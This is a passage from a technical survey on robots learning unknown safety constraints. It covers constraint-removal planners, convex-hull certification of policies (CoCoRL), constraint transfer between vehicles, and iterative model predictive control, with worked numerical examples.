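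The planner that minimises violations solves the minimum constraint removal problem, which is to find the fewest constraints whose removal would open a path from start to goal. Hauser (2013) formulated this problem in *The Minimum Constraint Removal Problem with Three Robotics Applications*. If each sampled θ counts as one constraint, a path that violates 25 of 100 samples has an estimated risk of 25%.

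This is harder than finding a shortest path. As *Fully Persistent Spatial Data Structures for Efficient Queries in Path-Dependent Motion Planning* (2022) explains, the planner must count each violated constraint only once, so it may need to keep several paths to the same place. Suppose one path reaches a doorway after violating constraint 1, and another after violating constraints 2 and 3. If the only way on from the doorway violates 2 and 3, the first path ends with three violations and the second with two, although the first had fewer at the doorway. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the obstacles have no holes and each overlaps only a constant number of others. Hauser's planner starts with a low limit on violations and raises it from time to time as the roadmap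 grows.

Chou and colleagues tried this planner on a two-dimensional map with a curved obstacle. The first path violated one of the 100 sampled constraints. Their contingency plan for a collision at that spot violated none of the constraints sampled from the updated belief.

For the arm they used the other planner, which treats the task as a Blindfolded Traveler's Problem, the graph model mentioned in the worked example. Each edge e of the roadmap has a length w(e) and a probability of being blocked, and the robot finds out whether an edge is open only by trying it. If an obstacle lies a fraction η of the way along, the trip there and back costs 2ηw(e). Saund, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *The Blindfolded Traveler's Problem*, prove that deciding whether a policy with a given expected cost exists is NP-complete when the belief is an explicit list of possible worlds. They therefore use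 a shortcut, in which the robot finds the shortest path under the adjusted lengths

w(e) − α ln P(e is open),

tries the first edge, updates its belief and plans again. A larger α makes the robot accept longer detours to avoid edges that may be blocked. Chou and colleagues estimate P from the sampled constraints, on a roadmap with 5,000 positions.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so it gives the right chance of a whole path being open only when the edges are independent. If the ceiling route in the worked example consisted of 20 edges, the shortcut would add a penalty of 5.75α instead of 0.29α, the correct penalty for the route's real 75% chance of safety. The shortcut can also overestimate the chance that a path is open. In an example from Saund and colleagues, exactly one of two uncertain edges is open. A path that needs both is certainly blocked, but multiplying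 the two probabilities of 1/2 gives it a 1/4 chance of being open.

Minimum constraint removal avoids this error because it counts each sampled constraint once, however many edges that constraint blocks. But neither planner keeps the exact risk guarantee that the quadrotor's planner had, because 100 samples can miss constraints that matter. A path with a real risk of 5% has about a 0.6% chance of satisfying all 100 samples. The planner compares many paths and searches for those that look safest. Among 1,000 paths with this risk, about six would be expected to look perfectly safe.

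Sampling didn't cause the collision with the object. Even a planner that used every θ in F_θ would have had the same wrong one-box model.

### What the path costs compare

Path cost here is the total distance moved in joint space, in radians, including any backtracking.

| Planner | Demonstrations | Obstacle model | Path cost (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-based | two, computed | one box, then two | 8.19 |
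| Belief-based | two, by a person in virtual reality | one box, then two | 7.78 |
| Belief-based | none | cells that could explain a contact | 18.24 |
| Optimistic | none | none | 143.31 |

Chou and colleagues ran no certified planner in this comparison, so it does not measure how much certainty adds to a plan's cost. It shows what can go wrong when the assumed constraint family is incorrect and when a planner is optimistic. The paper gives one cost per planner and no spread, so the small difference between 8.19 and 7.78 means little. With the human demonstrations, the arm also hit the object, and the learner again added a second box.

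The planner with a cost of 18.24 lacked both the demonstrations and the box model, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It instead used collision hypothesis sets, from Saund and Berenson's *Motion Planning for Manipulators in Unknown Environments with Contact Sensing Uncertainty*. After a contact, the robot lists every small cell of space that could have caused it, and later removes any that the arm passes through freely. The chance that a new motion is blocked is the share of the listed cells that it would sweep through. If a motion sweeps through 60 of the 300 listed cells, for example, the chance is 20%. This belief doesn't extend an obstacle beyond the listed cells, so the arm had to bump into the shelf several times to locate it.

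The optimistic planner assumed that every edge was open. When the arm hit something, the planner removed only that edge and tried the next-best path, which often ran into the same shelf. It had no demonstrations, so unlike the optimistic planner defined earlier, it could not avoid even the part of the shelf that demonstrations certify as unsafe.

The optimistic planner's cost was almost eight times that of the other planner without demonstrations, which is probably a larger gap than usual for an optimistic strategy. Saund and colleagues compared an optimistic strategy with their shortcut in five scenarios, two of them on a real arm, using collision hypothesis sets for both. With α = 1, the optimistic strategy's cost was between 1.6 and 4.4 times that of the shortcut.

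These comparisons also assume that the robot can collide safely. A collision adds to the cost only through the extra movement it causes, which may be reasonable when a slow arm hits a shelf but not when an arm hits a person.

### Keeping a second belief in reserve

When the data rule out the assumed family of constraint shapes, Chou and colleagues enlarge the family. Saund and colleagues instead keep two beliefs. One is a set of guesses about where an object of known shape might be, and the other is the collision hypothesis sets, which assume almost nothing about shape. The robot gives the guesses less weight if contacts push them towards positions that seemed unlikely at the start.

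The initial guesses in a simulated bookshelf task varied in quality. In the worst case, they described only a chair in the corner and none of the obstacles that mattered. The table gives path costs in radians for the shortcut with α = 1.

| Belief | Good guesses | Poorer guesses | Chair only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses about known objects | 6.1 | 8.4 | 117.2 |
| Collision hypothesis sets | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
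| Both, weighted | 7.0 | 8.4 | 11.7 |

Good guesses roughly halved the cost, while guesses based on the wrong object multiplied it by ten. In another task, where the arm had to reach into a box, the robot with only the chair guesses found no path, although one existed. A wrong family can therefore make a planner reject a feasible task as well as accept an unsafe plan. The weighted belief avoided both the failure and the tenfold cost.

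### The time needed after a bump

For the arm at the rack, finding the first set of consistent boxes took 20 minutes, and each round of planning took 5 to 20 minutes. Adding the single contact took 30 minutes, because the solver needs yes-or-no variables for which points are in collision. (A laser scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds, because each point is known to be free or blocked.) A run with one contact needed roughly 60 to 90 minutes of computing, which the path cost of 8.19 does not include.

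Preparing contingency plans would not have helped, because that method assumes there are no unmodelled obstacles. Chou and colleagues expect that planning could take about 15 seconds if the computer calculated in advance the space each motion sweeps through. They also suggest using fewer contact points, which would make the update faster but less accurate.

More recent work is much faster because it doesn't compute the whole set of consistent constraints. *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (Saleem, Yuan and Likhachev, 2025) combines collision hypothesis sets with a neural network that predicts which unseen cells are occupied. The network learned from random scenes of the same kind as the test scenes, such as shelves with partitions and household objects. On a real arm reaching into a cluttered shelf, locating contacts, predicting obstacles and planning took about six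 seconds per attempt. The task took 138 seconds on average with the network and 407.5 seconds without it.

The network's predictions can be wrong, so Saleem and colleagues use them only to penalize some motions. The planner rules a motion out only when actual contacts show that it is blocked. This approach solved 94% of 200 simulated shelf problems. Treating every cell with a predicted occupancy above 80% as a solid obstacle lowered the success rate to 89%, partly because false predictions made the planner report that no path existed when there was one.

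## Policies confined to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, in gridworlds and driving

At the rack, the learner certified space that no demonstration had passed through, because it assumed that the obstacle was a single box. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes no assumptions about shapes. Its method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), certifies policies instead of states. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. CoCoRL accepts a new policy only if its average behaviour is a mixture of the average behaviours of the demonstrated policies. It doesn't need to be given each demonstrator's goal, whereas Chou and colleagues' methods need the demonstrator's cost function, except for some unknown weights.

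### Limits on averages

The setting is a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with random outcomes. At time t the robot is in state s_t and takes action a_t, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on s_t and a_t. Each step earns a reward, which the robot tries to make large, and incurs one or more safety costs c_j. A policy π is safe if

J_j(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c_j(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ ξ_j for every j, with the sum over all time steps t.

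Here E is the average over many runs, ξ_j is the limit on cost j, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The learner is not given the costs, their limits, or the number of costs.

The constraints in the earlier cases applied to every state of every run, but these apply to averages over runs. If the limit is an average of two visits to a loading bay per trip, a policy that makes no visits on nine trips and 20 on the tenth satisfies it. A limit of zero is a complete ban, provided no cost is negative.

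CoCoRL assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features f(s, a), such as a feature that equals 1 when the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations of a policy are its expected totals of these features:

f(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ f(s_t, a_t) ].

If φ_j is the list of weights for cost j, then J_j(π) = φ_j · f(π), so a policy's feature expectations f(π) determine whether it is safe. If π₁ and π₂ are safe and a third policy has feature expectations λf(π₁) + (1 − λ)f(π₂), for some λ between 0 and 1, then the third policy's cost is λJ_j(π₁) + (1 − λ)J_j(π₂). Since J_j(π₁) and J_j(π₂) are both within the limit, their weighted average is too.

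One way to get such a mixture is to toss a weighted coin before each run and follow π₁ or π₂ accordingly. If one driver passes a tree on the left and another on the right, the coin toss sends the car safely round one side or the other, whereas averaging their paths would send it into the tree.

The example also shows why the choice of features matters. If the only feature were the car's sideways position, a policy that drove straight into the tree would have the same average position as the coin toss, so CoCoRL would certify it. The proof wouldn't apply, because hitting a tree can't be expressed as a weighted sum of sideways positions. With finitely many states and actions, the designer can avoid this problem by using one feature for each state–action pair. Otherwise, someone has to choose features whose weighted sums can express the safety constraints.

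The certified set S is the convex hull of the demonstrated feature expectations, which means all their weighted averages:

S = { Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ) : λᵢ ≥ 0, Σ λᵢ = 1 }.

The hull is always in one piece, unlike the certified-safe region in the room with the wall. Lindner and colleagues prove that it is also the largest set that the demonstrations can certify. For any point outside the hull, a flat boundary separates the point from the hull. That boundary could be one of the unknown limits, in which case every demonstration would be safe and the point would not.

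Even knowing the demonstrators' rewards wouldn't enlarge the certified set. If the hull were the entire safe set, each demonstrator's policy would still be the best safe one, because a policy that is best in a large set is also best in any smaller set that contains it. In the earlier example of a forbidden interval, evidence of danger enlarged the certified region only because the learner had assumed a single interval. CoCoRL allows any number of limits, so it can't use such evidence to certify more policies.

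### An example with two features

Suppose a cleaning robot spends an average of x minutes per shift in front of a lift and y minutes in front of the stairs. The robot isn't given the true limits, which are x ≤ 4, y ≤ 3 and x + y ≤ 5. Ignoring discounting, suppose also that it can achieve any non-negative averages. The safe set is then a pentagon with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 3).

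Three demonstrators have different aims. The first values a minute by the lift at 2 and a minute by the stairs at 1, so the best safe choice is (4, 1). The second values the lift at −1 and the stairs at 1, and chooses (0, 3). The third dislikes both places and chooses (0, 0). The hull is the triangle with these three points as its corners.

On a new task, a minute by the lift is worth 2 and a minute by the stairs is worth 3. The best safe policy is (2, 3), worth 13, but it lies outside the triangle. The best certified policy is (4, 1), worth 11. The robot can't certify (2, 3) because all three demonstrations also fit a limit of x + 2y ≤ 6, which would forbid it.

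The hull also excludes (4, 0), although this policy spends no more time in front of the lift or the stairs than the demonstrated (4, 1). CoCoRL allows costs with negative weights, so a hidden limit might require some time by the stairs. A designer who knew that spending less time in either place never reduces safety could also certify (4, 0).

### Policy regret and the number of demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues call the loss from using only certified policies the policy regret. If G_r(π) is the expected return of π (its total discounted reward) under reward r, and F is the true safe set, the policy regret is

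R(r, S) = max over π in F of G_r(π) − max over π in S of G_r(π).

In the new cleaning task it is 13 − 11 = 2. It can't be negative, because S lies inside F.

Their convergence theorem assumes that each demonstration is optimal for its own reward, and that the rewards of the demonstrators and of new tasks come from the same distribution. Let V be an upper bound on the number of vertices, or corners, of the true safe set. If the number of demonstrations k satisfies

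k ≥ log(δ/V) / log(1 − δ/V),

then a new task has positive regret with probability at most δ.

The theorem counts vertices because a reward that is a weighted sum of the features always has an optimum at a vertex. There can be regret only if no earlier demonstrator chose the vertex that is best for the new task. Assuming that each reward has a single best vertex, a vertex that is best for a share p of tasks has probability p(1 − p)ᵏ of being best for the next task but missing from the first k demonstrations. If p is below δ/V, this probability is also below δ/V because the vertex is so seldom best. Otherwise, it is at most δ/V once k is large enough, because the vertex has probably appeared by then. The probabilities for the V vertices therefore add up to at most δ.

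For the cleaning robot, V is 5. With δ = 0.1, the theorem's bound is 194 demonstrations, far more than necessary. If each corner is best for a fifth of tasks, the chance of regret after k demonstrations is 0.8ᵏ, which drops below 0.1 at k = 11. More generally, a corner that is best for a fraction p of tasks adds p(1 − p)ᵏ to the chance of regret. This term is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), and summing that maximum over the five corners shows that 18 demonstrations are enough even in the worst case.

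The number of vertices can grow quickly with the number of features, d. For n limits, it is typically of order n^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. With six features, doubling the number of limits can multiply the number of vertices by eight. The bounds on what the robot can physically do add more vertices, such as the corner at (0, 0).

Lindner's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), reports tests in a single-state world with 2, 4 or 6 features and 8, 12 or 16 limits. The learner needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but the number of limits made no noticeable difference. A likely reason is that the theorem counts any regret, however small. When there are many limits, neighbouring vertices tend to be close together, so missing one adds little regret.

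The theorem's assumption of perfect demonstrators is hard to relax. Lindner and colleagues also prove convergence for demonstrators who are more likely to choose better policies, with a parameter β that measures how reliably they do so. The bound becomes log(δ/V) / log(1 − exp(−βd/(1 − γ))), which is about 1.9 billion demonstrations for the cleaning robot with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Oddly, the bound gets worse as the demonstrators become more reliable. It proves that the regret eventually disappears, but it doesn't help a designer decide how much data to collect.

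Safety doesn't require optimal demonstrators, only safe ones. It does require accurate feature expectations, which the learner usually has to estimate from recordings. Lindner and colleagues give a sufficient number of recordings per demonstrator for keeping any violation below a tolerance ε with high probability. With three demonstrators, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the cleaning robot would need about 5,200 recorded runs from each. (For scale, a feature's discounted total can be at most 10.)

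Alternatively, the learner can put a confidence region around each estimate and certify only the points that lie in the hull for every combination of values in those regions. This gives exact safety with high probability, but the certified set can be empty when there are few recordings, and finding it takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

### New goals and fewer slips in a gridworld

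The first transfer tests used 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 limited cells. The agent earned a reward for reaching a goal, and hidden constraints restricted how often it could visit the limited cells. Lindner and colleagues drew the positions, rewards, costs and limits at random and discarded draws that left no safe policy. They used up to about 40 demonstrations and averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

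When the grid stayed the same, CoCoRL performed identically to an idealised form of imitation that stores the demonstrated policies and picks the one with the highest return under the new reward. This was true for both old and new goals. Every vertex of the hull is a demonstrated policy, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the hull's features, one of the demonstrated policies is always among the best in the hull. CoCoRL's success with new goals therefore came from choosing well among the demonstrated policies and required no new behaviour.

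When the dynamics changed, CoCoRL stayed safe but imitation didn't. During the demonstrations, the agent took a random action instead of the intended one 20% of the time, but in the test it always moved as intended. Suppose slips spoil one in five attempts to enter a cell with a limit of four visits per run on average. A policy that makes five attempts per run averages four visits with slips and five without, so copying it breaks the limit in the test. CoCoRL instead calculates each candidate policy's feature expectations under the new dynamics and requires them to lie in the hull of the demonstrations' feature expectations. That hull remains valid because the unknown limits apply to visits, which are counted the same way in both grids.

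For this to work, the new dynamics must allow at least one policy in the old hull. Removing slips can't rule out every such policy, at least for features that count visits to cells, because a robot that always moves as intended can reproduce the slips by choosing random actions. Adding slips might, because an unreliable robot can't reproduce precise movements. Lindner reports an earlier version of the experiment, on 3 × 3 grids, that raised the slip rate from zero to 20%, and CoCoRL still found safe policies.

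### Going straight after seeing only turns

The larger test used a driving simulator, highway-env, in which a car approaches a four-way intersection and can turn left, turn right or go straight. Lindner and colleagues generated synthetic demonstrations by optimising a driving controller for many rewards under a shared set of constraints. To test a new task, they used only demonstrations of left and right turns and then rewarded the car for going straight. To test new dynamics, they used demonstrations among very defensive drivers and then surrounded the car with very aggressive ones.

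CoCoRL can certify going straight even though every demonstrated car turned, because Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only four features, which record unsafe events such as crashing and leaving the street. A car can go straight with the same rates of unsafe events as a mixture of cars that turned. CoCoRL can produce this new behaviour because the reward depends on things that these features don't record. If one of the features recorded whether the car had gone straight, its value would be zero in every demonstration and so in every mixture, and CoCoRL could not certify going straight.

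Leaving features out enlarges the certified set, but it assumes that no hidden limit depends on them. For example, the demonstrators may all have turned because the road ahead had a "no entry" sign. A learner without a feature for going straight would then certify a policy that breaks the rule. The choice of features plays the same role here as the assumed number of boxes did for the robot arm.

"Safe" also has a weaker meaning here than in the maze. One limit required collisions in fewer than 5% of time steps, so a policy could satisfy it and still crash occasionally.

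### When the car stood still

Lindner and colleagues searched for a policy in the hull with a constrained version of the cross-entropy method, which draws many controllers at random, keeps the best, draws new ones close to those, and repeats. With few demonstrations the hull was small, and the optimiser sometimes found no controller inside it. If the hull covered a tenth of the range of each of the four features, and random controllers were spread evenly over those ranges, one in 10,000 would land inside.

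Whenever this happened, the car used a fallback controller that stopped it before the intersection and kept it there, for a return of zero. The paper describes the failures as occasional and shows their frequency only as bars in graphs, without numbers. High returns required about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, a low average return may mean that the car stood still in some runs, or that it moved but the small hull restricted it to poor policies.

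No certified plan existed for the quadrotor with the payload. At the intersection, a certified policy always existed as long as the other drivers stayed the same, because every demonstrated policy lies in the hull, so the failures in that test came entirely from the search. Starting the optimiser from a demonstrated controller would have given it a certified policy immediately. On a familiar task, some of the demonstrated controllers would already have earned a good return, and for going straight they would at least have been a safe starting point. This guarantee does not hold with aggressive drivers, because the same controller can have more crashes than it had among defensive ones.

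The fallback also relies on knowledge that didn't come from the demonstrations, since someone had to decide that a stationary car was safe. The certificate covers only the final policy, and the optimiser had to try many controllers, including unsafe ones, among the aggressive drivers, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

The table summarises both sets of tests.

| Test | CoCoRL | Best demonstrated policy | Inverse reinforcement learning |
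|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same task | Safe, approaches the best safe return | Same as CoCoRL | Unsafe |
| Grid, new goals | Safe, approaches the best safe return | Same as CoCoRL | Unsafe |
| Grid, slips removed | Safe, approaches the best safe return | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Intersection, same task | Safe | Safe, with a higher return | Often unsafe |
| Intersection, going straight | Safe | Much lower return | Violations more frequent than on the same task |
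| Intersection, aggressive drivers | Safe | Unsafe | Often unsafe |

Lindner and colleagues confirmed that every policy the optimiser found in the hull satisfied the constraints. But the intersection results come from only five random seeds, and a method that failed on a third of seeds would still pass all five about 13% of the time.

### Why one penalty doesn't fit every task

The inverse reinforcement learning methods modelled the constraints as a penalty added to the reward. One averaged the rewards inferred from all the demonstrators, one learned a shared penalty together with each demonstrator's reward, and one learned a shared penalty with the true rewards given. At the intersection, crashes also lowered the reward, and the resulting policies usually avoided them. But the policies ignored limits that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit and the required distance from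 other cars.

The wall example in the journal paper by Chou and colleagues showed that a penalty learned from one start can fail from another. When the constraint limits an average, a penalty can fail even on the original task. Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 and the hidden limit allows the robot to take it on up to 30% of trips. The best safe policy takes it on 30% of trips. For that policy to be optimal without a constraint, the penalty must be 1, so that taking the shortcut and avoiding it are equally good. But then the unsafe policy of taking it on every trip is also optimal. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems every reward inferred in this way has an unsafe optimal policy.

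If the shortcut is worth 10 on another task, the penalty has to be exactly 10, so no single penalty explains both demonstrators, even if the learner knows their rewards. With a penalty of 1 on the second task, the robot would take the shortcut every time, more than three times as often as the limit allows.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general account. They add a strictly convex term to the problem, for example one that favours random choices, which removes the ties between optimal policies. If some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare, the constrained problem then has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the reward

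r − κ₁c₁ − κ₂c₂ − …

Each number κ_j sets the weight of the penalty for using up the corresponding limit. With the right weights, a penalty can fit the original task perfectly, but those weights change with the reward, the limits or the dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that a reward with the old weights built in isn't guaranteed to work under new dynamics or limits.

### Moving a constraint to a different vehicle

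CoCoRL stayed safe among the aggressive drivers because its features recorded unsafe events, such as crashes, which are unsafe regardless of who else is on the road. Many other methods learn which *states* to avoid. Qadri and colleagues found that these may include every state where failure has become inevitable for the demonstrator's vehicle, so the result can depend on that vehicle.

Researchers in safe control call this set the backward reachable tube. It contains every state from which, whatever the vehicle does, some disturbance such as wind can make it fail. A policy that enters the tube can no longer guarantee avoiding failure, so a demonstrator told only to avoid a tree has the same optimal policies as one told to avoid the tree's whole tube.

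The learning algorithm that Qadri and colleagues analyse starts with no constraint and trains a policy that includes some randomness, so this policy visits every state with positive probability. Next it trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The best classifier gives state s the score

log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ is how often each policy visits the state. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert's policy also includes enough randomness to reach every state outside the tube, the infinite scores mark exactly the tube. With less varied demonstrations, safe states that the expert happened not to visit get infinite scores as well.

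Qadri and colleagues tested their algorithm on two simulated cars steering around a circular obstacle. One car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, the other by only 0.7. From about 200 demonstrations per car, the algorithm inferred a larger forbidden region for the less agile car. Both regions resembled the tubes that a numerical solver calculated from the true obstacle, and the researchers attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations covered poorly.

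Suppose a lorry brakes at 4 m/s² and a car at 8 m/s². From 20 m/s, the lorry needs 50 metres to stop and the car needs 25. A constraint learned from the lorry forbids being within 50 metres of an obstacle at that speed. The car can use this constraint safely, but it has to start slowing down 25 metres earlier than necessary, and a task that requires it to hold 20 m/s through those 25 metres becomes impossible.

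In the other direction, a constraint learned from the car forbids only the last 25 metres. Treating every other state as safe for the lorry would be dangerous, because a lorry travelling at 20 m/s with 30 metres left can no longer stop in time. But a planner that simulates the lorry's whole trajectory would reject that state, since the lorry would enter the forbidden region even while braking.

Qadri and colleagues argue that moving a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle to a less agile one makes the plan overcautious. That doesn't follow if the two vehicles differ only in how strongly they can brake and steer. Any state that is hopeless for the more agile vehicle is also hopeless for the less agile one, which therefore loses nothing by avoiding it. Overcaution arises only when the demonstrator was less agile than the robot that uses the constraint.

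CoCoRL can have the same problem if its features describe raw states, such as combinations of position and speed. A hull built from the lorry's demonstrations would then exclude the car's late braking, although late braking is safe for the car. If the features described unsafe events instead, it wouldn't matter how early each vehicle brakes. With either kind of feature, the certificate is sound for the new vehicle if the same limits apply and the learner calculates the feature expectations with the new vehicle's dynamics. If the limits are different, for example because a heavier vehicle may not use a certain bridge, the old hull can't certify that a policy is safe for the new vehicle.

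To recover the obstacle itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. If any one constraint wrongly omits part of the obstacle, the combination omits it too. When the vehicles differ only in agility, the most agile one has the smallest tube, so demonstrations from the others would add nothing if the learning were perfect.

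In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose demonstrations for learning a reward. Earlier work had shown that a reward can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Their method first cycles through all available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then requests demonstrations under whichever dynamics would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. This substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed, and their bound on that number grows at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available.

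## Repeated tasks in which each run enlarges the estimated safe region

CoCoRL's certified set grows only when someone supplies another demonstration. A robot that repeats one task can record its own runs, and it can learn even from failed runs if it can tell afterwards which states broke a limit. *Learning to Satisfy Unknown Constraints in Iterative MPC* (Bujarbaruah, Vallon and Borrelli, 2020) presents a controller for this situation. Its motivating example is a robot arm playing kendama, a ball-and-cup game, after someone has put up a wall nearby without warning.

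Their controller, like the one in *DEMONSTRATE*, uses model predictive control (MPC), so it replans a short stretch ahead at every time step. In the robust version, each plan must satisfy the constraints under every disturbance the designer considers possible.

### Two estimates of the allowed set

The state evolves as x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, where u_t is the control and w_t is a random disturbance within a known range. The designer knows A and B. The unknown constraints are also linear, so the allowed set is convex: every point on the straight line between two allowed states is also allowed. This excludes an obstacle in the middle of a room, because a line from one side of it to the other would pass through it.

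Every run starts from the same state and continues to the end even if it breaks a limit, which suits a simulator better than a real robot arm that could hit a wall. A checker then labels each visited state as allowed or forbidden. On the first run, the controller applies only the constraints the designer already knows, so it plans optimistically.

After each run, the controller can estimate the allowed set in two ways. The cautious estimate is the convex hull of all the allowed states visited so far, including those from failed runs. (CoCoRL builds its hull from policies instead.) The true allowed set is convex, so it contains the hull. If the true set can have any number of faces, the hull is exactly the certified-safe region, because the true set might be no larger than the hull.

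The less conservative estimate comes from a support vector machine, a standard classifier, which draws a curved boundary between the allowed and forbidden states. The controller samples 1,000 points, keeps those on the allowed side, and uses their convex hull as the new limits. This estimate can include forbidden states. If it is too small for any plan to exist, Bujarbaruah and colleagues suggest rescaling it until one does, but they don't analyse how that affects safety.

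### What the two guarantees require

Bujarbaruah and colleagues prove that once the controller finds a plan that stays inside the cautious hull under every possible disturbance, that run and every later one will break no constraints. They do not say how many runs it takes before such a plan must exist. One run is not enough in their example, because the state after the first step can lie anywhere in a square with sides of length 1. The hull must contain the whole square, and a single run visits only one point of it. Until the hull is large enough, the controller uses the classifier's estimate and may break constraints.

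Once the controller plans inside the hull, every new state lies inside it too, so the hull stops growing. Only the earlier, riskier runs enlarge it. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, the robot avoids this problem by taking noisy measurements of the constraint function, instead of learning only whether a state is allowed. It stays inside a pessimistic estimate of the allowed set and samples where it is still unsure of the function's value.

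For a failure limit ε above zero, the controller keeps the classifier's estimate fixed and counts runs without a violation. It needs

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

clean runs in a row to conclude, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a fraction ε of runs will fail. The reason is that an estimate with a failure probability above ε would survive N runs with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the formula keeps that at or below β. With β = 0.05, a limit of 50% takes 5 clean runs, a limit of 30% takes 9, and a limit of 1% takes 299. No number of clean runs is enough for a limit of zero.

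A violation changes the estimate, so the count has to start again. The confidence applies to each estimate separately, so if the controller tests five estimates in turn, the chance that a bad one passes can be as high as 5β.

### A cart with two hidden limits

The paper simulates a system with two state variables, which we can think of as the position x₁ and velocity x₂ of a cart. The cart starts at position −15 with velocity 15, and the controller tries to bring it to rest at position 5. The hidden limits are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 5. Without disturbances, x₁ + x₂ is the cart's position one step later, so the first limit forbids any velocity that would carry the cart past 5 in the next step. The target lies at the corner where the two limits meet.

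Each run lasts 10 steps, and the controller plans 4 steps ahead. The cost adds up 10 times the squared distance from the target and twice the squared control input. Bujarbaruah and colleagues first made two runs with random inputs to give the classifier varied data. They then tested each final estimate on the same 100 disturbance sequences.

| Chosen failure limit ε | Estimate | First run with the final estimate | Failed test runs | Average cost (1 = constraints known) |
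|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Convex hull | 4 | 0 of 100 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | Classifier | 5 | 1 of 100 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | Classifier | 3 | 4 of 100 | 0.93 |

Planning only through states certified as safe raised the cost by 4% compared with a controller that knew the constraints. Both this figure and the table leave out the risk taken during the learning runs.

The other two controllers had lower costs than the one that knew the constraints because their estimates of the safe region included some forbidden states. Violations explain at most part of the reduction. In the last row, the 96 runs that didn't fail broke no limit, and their average cost was at most 0.93/0.96, or about 0.97, which is the value if the four failed runs had zero cost. The controller that knew the constraints had to leave a margin for the worst possible disturbances, which rarely occur, and that margin probably accounts for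 the rest of the reduction.

The failure rates were far below the chosen limits because ε only determines how many failure-free runs the test requires. An estimate that fails 1% of the time passes a nine-run test about 91% of the time. A looser limit requires fewer runs, so an estimate that is too large is more likely to pass. The results fit this pattern, but the difference between one failure and four is too small to confirm it. The final estimates also depend on the disturbances that occurred during learning, and the example shows only one estimate for each limit.

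### Stored states as safe places to end a plan

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, instead use repetition to lower the cost of the task. Their controller is given all the constraints. It needs one successful run to start from, but that run can be poor, such as a very slow lap by a race car.

A controller that looks only a few steps ahead can end its plan somewhere hopeless, like the car at full speed two metres from a tree. Rosolia and Borrelli prevent this by storing every state from every successful run. Each short plan must end at a stored state, from which the controller already knows a safe way to the goal. At every time step it minimises

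h(x₀, u₀) + … + h(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + Q(x_N), with x_N a stored state.

Here h is the cost of one step, N is the number of steps planned, and Q(x_N) is the lowest recorded cost of getting from x_N to the goal.

This gives the controller *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if it has a valid plan now, it will have one at the next step. After executing the first step of its plan, it can keep the rest and append the control that a previous run used at x_N. The extended plan again ends at a stored state. At the start of a run, the controller can copy the previous run, so it always has a first plan.

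By the same argument, the cost never rises from one run to the next. Suppose the last run cost 40. The controller could repeat it, so its best plan costs 40 or less, say 35. If the first step costs 3, the rest of that plan costs 32, and replanning can only match or lower that. The whole run therefore costs at most 35.

In a test with a linear system, the cost fell from 57.20 to 49.93 after one run and then settled at 49.92, which matched the exact optimum. In another test, a simulated car had to drive around an elliptical obstacle and stop 54 units from its start. The first run took 39 time steps, and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16. Even without the obstacle, the car would need 15 steps under the same acceleration limit, so the final run was at most one step slower than the optimum.

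When the constraints are known, only the last state of each plan has to be a stored state. The earlier states can be new, because the controller can check them against the constraints, and a successful run adds them to the store. If the constraints are unknown, the controller can't make this check, so a plan with guaranteed safety must stay inside the hull from beginning to end.

The proofs assume an exact model without disturbances. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) extends the method to linear systems with disturbances, where the usual argument about shifting the old plan forward no longer works. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) also lets the controller learn unknown model parameters while it runs.

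*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) explains that, for linear systems with convex constraints, plans can end anywhere in the convex hull of the stored states. *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026) uses such a hull for race cars, whose dynamics are not linear, so the evidence for safety comes from experiments. The controller penalises leaving the track or ending outside the hull, and adjusts the penalties as it drives. In simulation, the car stayed on the track through all 150 laps. On a grass track, a one-fifth-scale car increased its average speed from 2 to 3.5 metres per second.

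### Several robots with different costs

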